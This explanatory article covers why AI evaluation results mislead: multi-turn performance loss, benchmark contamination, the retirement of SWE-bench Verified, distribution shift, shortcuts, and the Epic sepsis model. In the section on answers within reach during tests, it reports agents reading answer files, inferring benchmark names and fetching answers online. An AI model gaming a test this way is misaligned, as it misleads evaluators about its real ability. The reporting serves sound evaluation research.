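*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models cope when users explain what they want bit by bit, as people often do. The study split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school maths. One problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. A second language model played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to suit the conversation. The study ran each instruction ten times at temperature 1 on each of 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

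Models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction one piece at a time than when they received it all at once. The new wording explains little of the drop. When the models received all the pieces together as a bulleted list, they kept 95% of their original score, though three of the smaller models kept only 86% to 92%.

Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of an instruction, roughly its best performance, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), reports a 15% fall in aptitude.

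That split needs careful interpretation because four of the six kinds of task are scored simply as right or wrong. If a model's chance of solving a problem drops from 95% to 60%, its best runs still score 100 but its worst now score 0, so nearly all the loss counts as unreliability. A modest fall in aptitude can therefore accompany a large fall in the chance of success on each attempt. Conversation made the models more like agent B above. They could still solve most of the problems on some runs, but far fewer of them on all runs.

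"Unreliability" here also mixes consistency with robustness, since the simulated user worded its messages differently from run to run. A follow-up test at lower temperatures partly separates the two. On complete instructions, setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversations, its unreliability was still 29.7 points when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature zero. A one-token difference in an early reply can change the user's next message and everything that follows.

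In the transcripts, the models often proposed a full solution too early, guessed the missing details and then built on those guesses even after the user had supplied the real ones, which may explain why they did badly. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, but it scored 91 when given the same information in a fresh conversation. The early replies apparently hurt its performance even when it no longer needed to remember anything. On a translation task, where each new message only added sentences to translate, the two models tested showed no clear loss.

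*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that revealing the pieces in random order can make a request incoherent, for instance by changing a variable before anyone has defined it. Its experiments put the pieces in a logical order instead. The conference version of the original study describes a simulated user that picks whichever piece best fits the conversation, so the order wasn't simply random, though some awkward sequences may have remained. The scoring, however, favoured the conversations, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt, while a model with the complete instruction had only one try.

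Newer models still have the problem, but less severely. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that when Laban's team reran their experiment, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. A finding about multi-turn instructions was among those that had weakened but not disappeared.

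*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and up to 0.22 for the other three. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss. The main comparison used one run per instruction at temperature zero, so it can't show how much of the loss is unreliability.

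Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the damage. They replayed the conversations with every reply except the last replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Among tasks with a right-or-wrong score, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but made 195 of 1,329 successes fail. It helped a lot on tasks that involved issuing commands to other software but hurt on coding tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. Some of the fixes may be luck, since a conversation that failed once might succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. When the team repeated 60 of its most influential single-reply edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect on all three runs.

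Training can remove much of the loss, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, first trained five open models to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. They then trained each model so that its final answer in a conversation matched the answer it gave when it had all the information in one message. On school maths problems, the models lost at least 31% of their single-message performance in conversations before training, but recovered 92% to 100% of that performance afterwards. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models already had the ability to solve the problems. It isn't clear how well the method would work on the largest models, or on tasks that are harder to check than school maths.

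### What voting and deterministic serving can repair

One remedy for run-to-run variation is majority voting, which means running the request several times and returning the most common answer. If agent B's tasks have yes-or-no answers, a vote of five runs raises its success rate from 70% to 84%, and a vote of 21 runs to 97%. Voting reduces variance but not bias, so it doesn't help agent A, which gives the same wrong answer every time to the 30 tasks it can't solve.

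When the wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting lowers accuracy. The chatbot that gets 40% of "money back" requests right would get only 32% right with a vote of five, and almost none with a vote of several hundred. With the larger vote, its success rate over all customers would fall from 70% to about 50%, even though its answers to each wording would be almost perfectly consistent. A better method is to reword the request at random before each run and take the most common answer. Each run is then right 70% of the time, whichever wording the customer used, and a vote of 21 runs is right 97% of the time. This works only if the rewordings preserve the meaning and the model handles enough of them well.

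When a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen by vote, a correct answer that appears in 40% of runs can still win if the wrong answers differ from each other. But voting requires deciding which answers count as the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and it can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending money.

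Deterministic serving, which the Thinking Machines fix provides at temperature zero, makes failures repeatable. An engineer can reproduce the exact reply a customer complained about, and an auditor can check that a recorded answer came from the model. But it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. Suppose a provider picked one of agent B's usual runs at random for each task and always repeated it. B would then resemble agent A, with about 70 tasks always right and 30 always wrong. Its pass^5 would rise from 17% to about 70% and its pass@5 would fall from 99.8% to about 70%, with no gain in average accuracy. A customer who changed a few words might still get a different decision.

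Making the system deterministic also removes a useful warning. If five runs split three to two on a refund, the airline can see that the decision was close and pass the case to a clerk. A deterministic system gives the same reply all five times, so the airline can't tell from the replies how close the decision was.

Variation is most valuable when a correct answer is easy to recognise. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate many versions of a function and keep one that passes, so a high pass@k matters more than a high pass^k. People who ask for ten headline ideas want them to differ, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent's consistency score for open-ended creative work should leave out how much its path varies between runs. Variation can also help someone whose conversation has gone wrong. Laban and colleagues advise asking the model to gather all the requirements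 into one message, then starting a new chat with that message, so that the model can try again without its earlier mistakes in the conversation.

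## How does overfitting make test results misleading?

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but every run uses the same questions. If a model has learned quirks of those questions, its score can be steady from run to run and still overstate how well it will do on other questions.

### A line and a curve through six points

A restaurant delivers up to 7 km away and wants to predict how long each delivery will take. The true average is 10 minutes plus 5 minutes per kilometre, and traffic adds or removes a minute or two. The restaurant doesn't know this rule and has records of only six deliveries:

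| Distance (km) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 16 | 18 | 27 | 29 | 36 | 39 |

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, and the best-fitting line misses the recorded times by just over a minute on average. A polynomial of degree five, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₅x⁵, has six adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all six points. But for a 7 km delivery, where the true average is 45 minutes, the line predicts 44.6 minutes and the polynomial predicts −39 minutes.

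If the 4 km delivery had taken 32 minutes instead of 29, the line's prediction for 7 km would rise by less than a minute, to 45.4 minutes, but the polynomial's would rise by an hour, to 21 minutes. The polynomial is steadier between the recorded distances. At 5.5 km, the same change would move its prediction by only about two and a half minutes.

Grote and colleagues use the same pair of functions to explain capacity, which is roughly how much the best-fitting function in a family changes when the data change slightly. Straight lines have low capacity and degree-five polynomials have more. A perfect fit by a high-capacity family is weak evidence that the fitted function captures a real pattern, because the family could have fitted almost any six delivery times equally well.

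Regularisation reduces overfitting by adding a penalty for complexity, so that training minimises

training error + λ × complexity

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty shrinks the polynomial's departures from the best straight line to a twentieth of their size, its prediction for 7 km goes from minus 39 minutes to about 40. Too strong a penalty would flatten real patterns as well.

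Early stopping works on models that learn in many small steps, such as neural networks. These models often learn broad patterns before the peculiarities of single examples. Developers therefore set some examples aside as validation data, measure the error on them during training, and stop when the error no longer falls. They usually use validation data to choose λ too. Because they have used the validation data to choose the model, they need separate test data to estimate its accuracy.

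### What untouched test data guarantees

If developers settle on a model before they look at n randomly drawn test examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For any model tested on 1,000 examples, there is at most a 5% chance that the test result is off by 4.3 percentage points or more. The spam filter's margin of 1.5 points was narrower because results vary less when accuracy is close to 100%. The formula assumes that the test examples are drawn at random from the distribution the model will be used on, so it gives no guarantee after a distribution shift.

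A test score no longer reliably predicts how a model will do on new questions if developers used the same test to choose the model. If 100 models answer yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, the best of them will typically get 62 or 63 right on a test of 100 questions. A developer who picks that model and publishes its score will mislead readers, because the high score came from luck and the model will get only about half of new questions right.

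If developers choose k models in advance and test them all, the chance that at least one score is off by ε or more is at most k times the bound above. With 1,000 examples, testing 1,000 models instead of one increases the margin at 95% confidence modestly, from 4.3 points to 7.3. But developers usually use one model's score to design the next, so this calculation doesn't apply. Grote and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds only if a test set is used once.

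Researchers nevertheless reuse well-known tests for years. In 2019, Recht and colleagues checked how this had affected results on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that had long been the standard test in computer vision. They built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues thought the drop was more likely due to slightly harder photographs than to test reuse. If years of choosing models by their ImageNet scores had caused the drop, the models that benefited most from this selection should have lost the most accuracy and fallen in the ranking.

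### Why very large models can fit everything and still generalise

Statistical learning theory also offers a guarantee based on training data alone. In the form that von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use, every classifier in a family satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error − training error ≤ R + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

R measures how well the family of classifiers can fit random labels. To find it, we replace every label with the result of a coin flip and choose the classifier in the family that reproduces the most labels. R is near 0 if that classifier does no better than chance, and 1 if it can always reproduce them all.

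Large neural networks can often fit random labels perfectly. R is then 1, and the formula gives only the trivial bound that the true error is at most 100%. Grote and colleagues point out that a network trained on pure noise will fit its training data very well and fail on new data. The classical account is therefore incomplete rather than wrong. The same networks often generalise well when the labels are real, which the formula allows but can't explain.

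One of the two well-known examples that Von Berg and colleagues cite is double descent, which Belkin and colleagues described in 2019. The error on test data rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit all its training examples, then falls as the model grows further. A degree-five polynomial fitted to six points is at the peak, because exactly one such polynomial passes through them all, even if it has to bend wildly. A model with far more adjustable numbers can fit the points in many ways, some much smoother. The extra size helps only if the training method tends to produce a smooth fit, as the usual methods often do. The peak is higher when the labels are noisy, and well-chosen regularisation can flatten it.

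In benign overfitting, a model fits even the noise in its training data and still predicts well. For example, a curve could follow the restaurant's straight line everywhere except within a metre of each recorded distance, where it jumps to the recorded time. It would fit all six records perfectly and predict nearly every new delivery as well as the line does. The model needs enough spare capacity to confine the noise to places where it rarely matters. In linear models, this means the data needs a few strong features that carry the pattern and very many weak ones over which the noise can spread. Even then, a customer who lives at one of the recorded distances still gets the noisy prediction.

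For classifiers, small changes in the input can matter in a similar way. Von Berg and colleagues define a classifier's stability S as the average distance from an input to the nearest input that would get a different answer. They prove that if a classifier with p parameters, where p is at least n, fits n noisy training examples better than the best possible classifier in its family would fit new ones, then, leaving out constants,

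S ≤ √(p / (n × d))

where d is the number of values in each input. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. With 60,000 parameters, the ceiling on stability is √(1/784), or 1/28. Raising it to 1 takes 60,000 × 784 parameters, about 47 million. The true requirement may be much lower, since images of digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could.

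The result holds only for certain well-behaved distributions. It sets an upper limit on stability, so extra parameters make stability possible but don't ensure it. In experiments on MNIST and a set of small photographs, wider networks were more stable and more accurate on test data. These results apply to data from the training distribution and may not hold under a distribution shift.

### Test questions in the training data

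Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which often include the tests that developers later use to measure them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a widely used training collection for questions from popular benchmarks and found 27.7% of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 32.6% of the harder half of ARC, a test of school science. For a model trained on this collection, those questions are no longer unseen, even if the model hasn't memorised them. Early stopping offers little protection if the validation questions have leaked too, because the error on them keeps falling as the model memorises them.

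Researchers can detect memorisation by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on the new version.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested for memorisation by comparing models' scores on original test questions and on paraphrases of them. They reasoned that a model with the skill being tested should do equally well on both, while a model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the paraphrases. To check the method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after adjustment for differences in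 difficulty. When Xiao and Cheng ranked models by their answers to paraphrased GSM8K questions, one of the most heavily contaminated models fell 17 places.

Among 47 public models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations, none moved more than three places in the ranking. However, the typical model showed no extra advantage on the original questions, so there was little contamination of this kind to change the ranking. The method also subtracts the gap found in Llama 2, which would hide any contamination that all the models share with Llama 2. The study therefore shows that these models' rankings stayed nearly the same, but not how much contamination had raised their scores.

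Leakage varies far more among some newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the test's next questions and answers in order, even reproducing the test's misspelling of "example". A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. By this rule, ERNIE leaked 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9%.

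When the study marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. But this adjustment also removes credit for questions ERNIE could have solved anyway. Its adjusted score on GSM8K was 17% because 80% of the questions had leaked. It answered about 86% of the rest correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones, though it may also have memorised some of the unleaked questions without reproducing them exactly. The leaks make ERNIE's original score untrustworthy, but they don't show that it is the weakest of the four.

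### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, and developers soon quoted scores on it in nearly every major model release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

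Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59% of them. For one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix could still fail. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

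Some models had seen solutions to the test problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description omitted, and correctly placed the parameter's introduction around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of it, for at least some problems. These results don't show how much having seen the solutions raised the models' scores.

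OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. Some have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass, while others require details that a model would have to guess or remember. By the time OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems, even if it passed every sound one.

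Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each problem, so nobody outside the company can recompute the scores using only the sound problems. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged evidence of memorisation in footnotes to their 2026 launch announcements, but kept reporting the scores.

### Answers within reach during the test

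An agent can also find the answers while taking the test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US distinguishes this from training data contamination because it can happen even when the test is newer than the model. In one CAISI evaluation, agents found the solution to a cybersecurity task that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

In 2026, the Princeton team behind the agent reliability study found three such routes in its own tests on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes them:

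- The file containing each task's input also contained the correct answer. The software gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder and read the whole file.
- The location of attached files included the benchmark's name, so an agent could work out which test it was taking and look for it online.
- Websites hosted copies of GAIA with the answers, and in many cases agents went straight to one of them. The team couldn't simply turn off web access, because many GAIA tasks require browsing.

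The team removed the answers from the input files and the benchmark's name from the file locations, and blocked the common sites that host GAIA. An agent could still find a copy that nobody knows about. Leaks like these can distort measures of consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer every time will also succeed every time.

*Glasseek* (2026) measured the effect on a web-research agent called Agents-A1, which tried to reach material from the benchmark in 11.2% of its runs. Filtering the agent's searches cut its accuracy on those tasks from 91.6% to 46.5%, and its overall accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%. The leaks alone would predict that overall drop of 5.1 points, since 11.2% of the 45.1-point drop on those tasks is about 5.1 points.

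### Which kind of test shows what went wrong?

A model that does well on a test and badly in use may have memorised the answers. But the test may instead have been easier than the real work, or the model may have a real ability that covers only some of the tasks its users bring. Different follow-up tests separate these cases:

| | New questions of the same kind and difficulty | Real tasks of the same kind, judged by users' standards | Other kinds of task |
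|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Score falls | Score falls | Unclear |
| Test easier than use | Score holds | Score falls | Unclear |
| Real but narrow ability | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls |

The research organisation METR found an example of a test that was easier than real use. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. Some of these were only untidy, but others didn't fix the bug. The maintainers were strict, approving only 68% of human changes that the projects had already accepted, but even after METR adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points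 below their test score. Testing the models on new bug reports with the same kind of automated tests wouldn't have revealed this gap.

The refund chatbot that handles single seats well but not group bookings has a real but narrow ability. A model that relies on a shortcut can look much the same, because it also does well on new questions of a familiar kind.

Fresh questions are a fair check only if they are as hard as the old ones. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases. Without a comparison, every model would have looked contaminated. The remedy is to subtract the drop of a model that hasn't seen the test:

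excess drop = drop of the model under test − drop of the clean model

If the model under test loses 25 points and the clean one loses 21, only 4 points suggest memorisation.

Without a clean model, a drop in score can be hard to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran two agents on 89 coding tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The agents may have memorised parts of the original tasks, their abilities may be too narrow to cope with the changes, or the changed tasks may be harder.

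Another coding benchmark provides more direct evidence of memorisation by Kimi. While solving 63 tasks, it mentioned rules from the hidden tests on nine, compared with one for its predecessor. Some matches could be good guesses. For example, it listed the vocal ranges that one music task's hidden test required, but harmony textbooks also give standard ranges. Earlier in 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker had edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed the hidden rule. Guessing is a less likely explanation for that result.

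Private tests keep the questions off the web. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) divides its 1,865 problems into a public set, an unpublished set, and a set drawn from the private code of 18 projects owned by startups. A model that does much better on the public set than on equally hard private problems has probably seen some of the public ones. But outsiders can't check a private test for the kinds of flaws OpenAI found in the public problems, and developers who keep choosing models by their score on a private test will eventually overfit to it as well. Ganhotra wants companies to document their internal tests as fully as public ones, citing a coding benchmark whose contents OpenAI didn't disclose when it reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5.

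Testers can also use software to generate new questions for each evaluation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compared generated multiple-choice questions with existing ones by asking models to reconstruct parts of a question that they shouldn't be able to infer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on the generated questions. They still sometimes succeeded on these new questions, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct reconstruction doesn't prove that a model memorised the question. If a generator keeps producing such patterns, the test can also become too easy, and a model that has learned them will do well on every new version.

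## Why do models that pass their tests fail in new settings?

A model that hasn't overfitted can still fail in a new setting, because its test data usually comes from the same source as its training data. Suppose a hospital collects 10,000 X-rays, trains a model on 8,000 of them and tests it on the other 2,000. The test images are new to the model, but they come from the same scanners, staff and kinds of patient. A high score is good evidence that the model will work on other X-rays from that hospital, but much weaker evidence that it will work on X-rays from anywhere else.

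### What can change between the test and real use

Let x be an input, such as an X-ray, and y the correct answer. A distribution gives each pair a probability, which can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer for input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of seeing x when the right answer is y.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't:

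P_use(x) ≠ P_test(x), but P_use(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

For example, a hospital with older patients sees more enlarged hearts, but a given X-ray calls for the same diagnosis there as elsewhere. Developers can then estimate the model's error rate at that hospital from their existing test results by giving each test image the weight P_use(x) / P_test(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. This doesn't work for images from a type of scanner that the test never included, because there are no results to reweight.

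In a label shift, the frequency of the answers changes:

P_use(y) ≠ P_test(y), but P_use(x | y) = P_test(x | y)

Suppose a model detects 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If half the test patients were ill, 90% of its alarms were correct. In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, only 32% of its alarms are correct, although its accuracy is 90% in both places. If the model reports probabilities, the clinic can adjust them for its lower rate of illness. A reported 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying by the clinic's odds of illness, 5 to 95, gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%.

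In a concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes:

P_use(y | x) ≠ P_test(y | x)

If two hospitals define a disease differently, the same patient record can count as a case in one and not in the other. The old labels are then wrong for the new purpose, so somebody has to label new examples. When a definition changes in this way over time, the change is called concept drift.

Real shifts often combine these changes, and theory offers little reassurance about the result. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the standard form of guarantee:

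|accuracy in test − accuracy in use| ≤ d

where d is a distance between the two distributions. One such distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of input-answer pairs. If d is 0.3, a model with 95% test accuracy could be right in use anywhere from 65% to 100% of the time.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a case that DeGrave and colleagues documented in 2021. Models learned to detect COVID-19 from public chest X-rays. The negative images came from a US National Institutes of Health collection, and the positive ones from a collection on GitHub. The collections also differed in ways unrelated to COVID-19, such as how much space the images showed above the patient's shoulders.

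The shortcut arises in four steps:

1. In the training data, knowing which collection an image came from is enough to know the diagnosis. Anything that distinguishes the collections therefore predicts the diagnosis too.
2. Training favours whatever reduces errors, whether or not it has a medical meaning. The space above the shoulders may be easier to pick up than faint changes in the lungs.
3. The test images come from the same two collections, so the shortcut works on them as well and the score is excellent.
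4. In a hospital that X-rays all its patients in the same way, the space above the shoulders no longer predicts anything.

Suppose the space matches the diagnosis in 95% of the collected images, while the visible lung changes indicate the right diagnosis in 80%. A model that uses only the space scores 95% on the test, but it scores 50% in a hospital where half the patients are infected and the space is unrelated to infection. A model that uses only the lungs scores 80% both on the test and in the hospital, but a developer who chooses between the models by test score will reject it.

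Doctors' habits can also create shortcuts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) mentions skin-cancer models that relied on ink marks. Doctors often mark moles they already find suspicious, so the ink predicts cancer in the training photographs.

Software that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer can expose a shortcut. In the COVID case, it highlighted areas outside the lungs. But it doesn't show how the model used a highlighted area. A more direct check is to crop out the space above the shoulders and see whether the diagnosis changes.

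Philosophers who judge a method by how often it produces true beliefs can argue that a shortcut matters only if it causes errors in practice. Vandenburgh disagrees. Someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief but doesn't know the time, and a doctor who relies on the COVID model is in a similar position even when the diagnosis is right. If reliability means performance under stated conditions, the first view seems correct, because a shortcut that holds throughout those conditions causes no failures. But users who don't know about the shortcut can't state the conditions properly, because they wouldn't think to specify that infected patients must be positioned differently from uninfected ones.

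### Equal test scores, different models

The same training procedure can also produce one model that uses a shortcut and another that doesn't, with nothing in the test to tell them apart. Suppose a model adds up two features, a lung sign u and a border sign v, with weights a and b:

score = a × u + b × v

Suppose a model diagnoses infection when a weighted sum of two features, u and v, is positive. In the training data, u and v are always equal, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same answers, and the data can't determine whether the weights should be 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Now suppose that in a new hospital v is always the opposite of u, but u is still positive for infected patients and negative for everyone else. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.8u, which is always right, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give −0.8u, which is always wrong.

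D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To show this happens in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst of the 50 models would typically differ by about 11 points on the pixelated images and by less than half a point on the ordinary ones.

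The medical experiments followed the same plan. Models that graded eye images for diabetic retinopathy had nearly the same accuracy on familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied more on a camera type missing from training. Models that classified skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. With BERT, an early Google language model, the seed affected how strongly stereotypes about gender and occupation influenced the answers.

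The 50 classifiers differ from one another because of chance during training, but each gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, unlike a chatbot, whose answers can vary between runs. A developer usually releases a single model, and running it again can't show that another seed would have produced one that copes better with pixelation. The developer could find this out by training several models with different seeds and comparing them on altered images, but only if they think to include pixelation.

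### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis during a hospital stay. Epic had developed the model with data from three health organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

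In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan, which wasn't one of the three health systems whose data Epic used to develop it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

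At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have needed to check about eight of them to find one case. The model also added little to what doctors already did. Wong, Otles and colleagues report that it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

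Moving to a new hospital explains only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases partly from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. This was a concept shift, because the same patient record could have a different correct answer under each definition.

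The model had also learned something like a shortcut. Orders for antibiotics were among its inputs, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
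| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only before doctors ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The model predicted sepsis no better than chance before doctors showed any sign of suspecting it. It also had fewer test results and orders to use at that stage, so the shortcut may not explain all of the drop in performance. But hospitals need an early warning system to work before their doctors act.

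The best evidence for differences between hospitals comes from a later study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across these hospitals, using figures obtained from the study's researchers. The two lowest values come from the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of patients. Combining this study with the two from Michigan, the review finds an average AUROC of 0.65.

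Epic released a new version in August 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company said it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new model uses an international consensus definition of sepsis and replaces the weighted sum with decision trees. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records.

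*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. On only the predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90, so it depends much less on their suspicions than the old one did.

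The results still varied by site. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60%, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. All four systems had retrained the model on local records before using it, so the study can't show how well the model works without retraining.

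In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local retraining at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, which is the usual method, but 0.62 when judged by whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. By the second method, it gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method makes the model look better partly because it ignores false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues mention another study, in which a locally retrained version had an AUROC of 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per prediction. Local retraining may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, though the hospitals differed too.

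Epic's customers have been slow to switch to the new version. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health organisations using it and more than 100 still using the old one.

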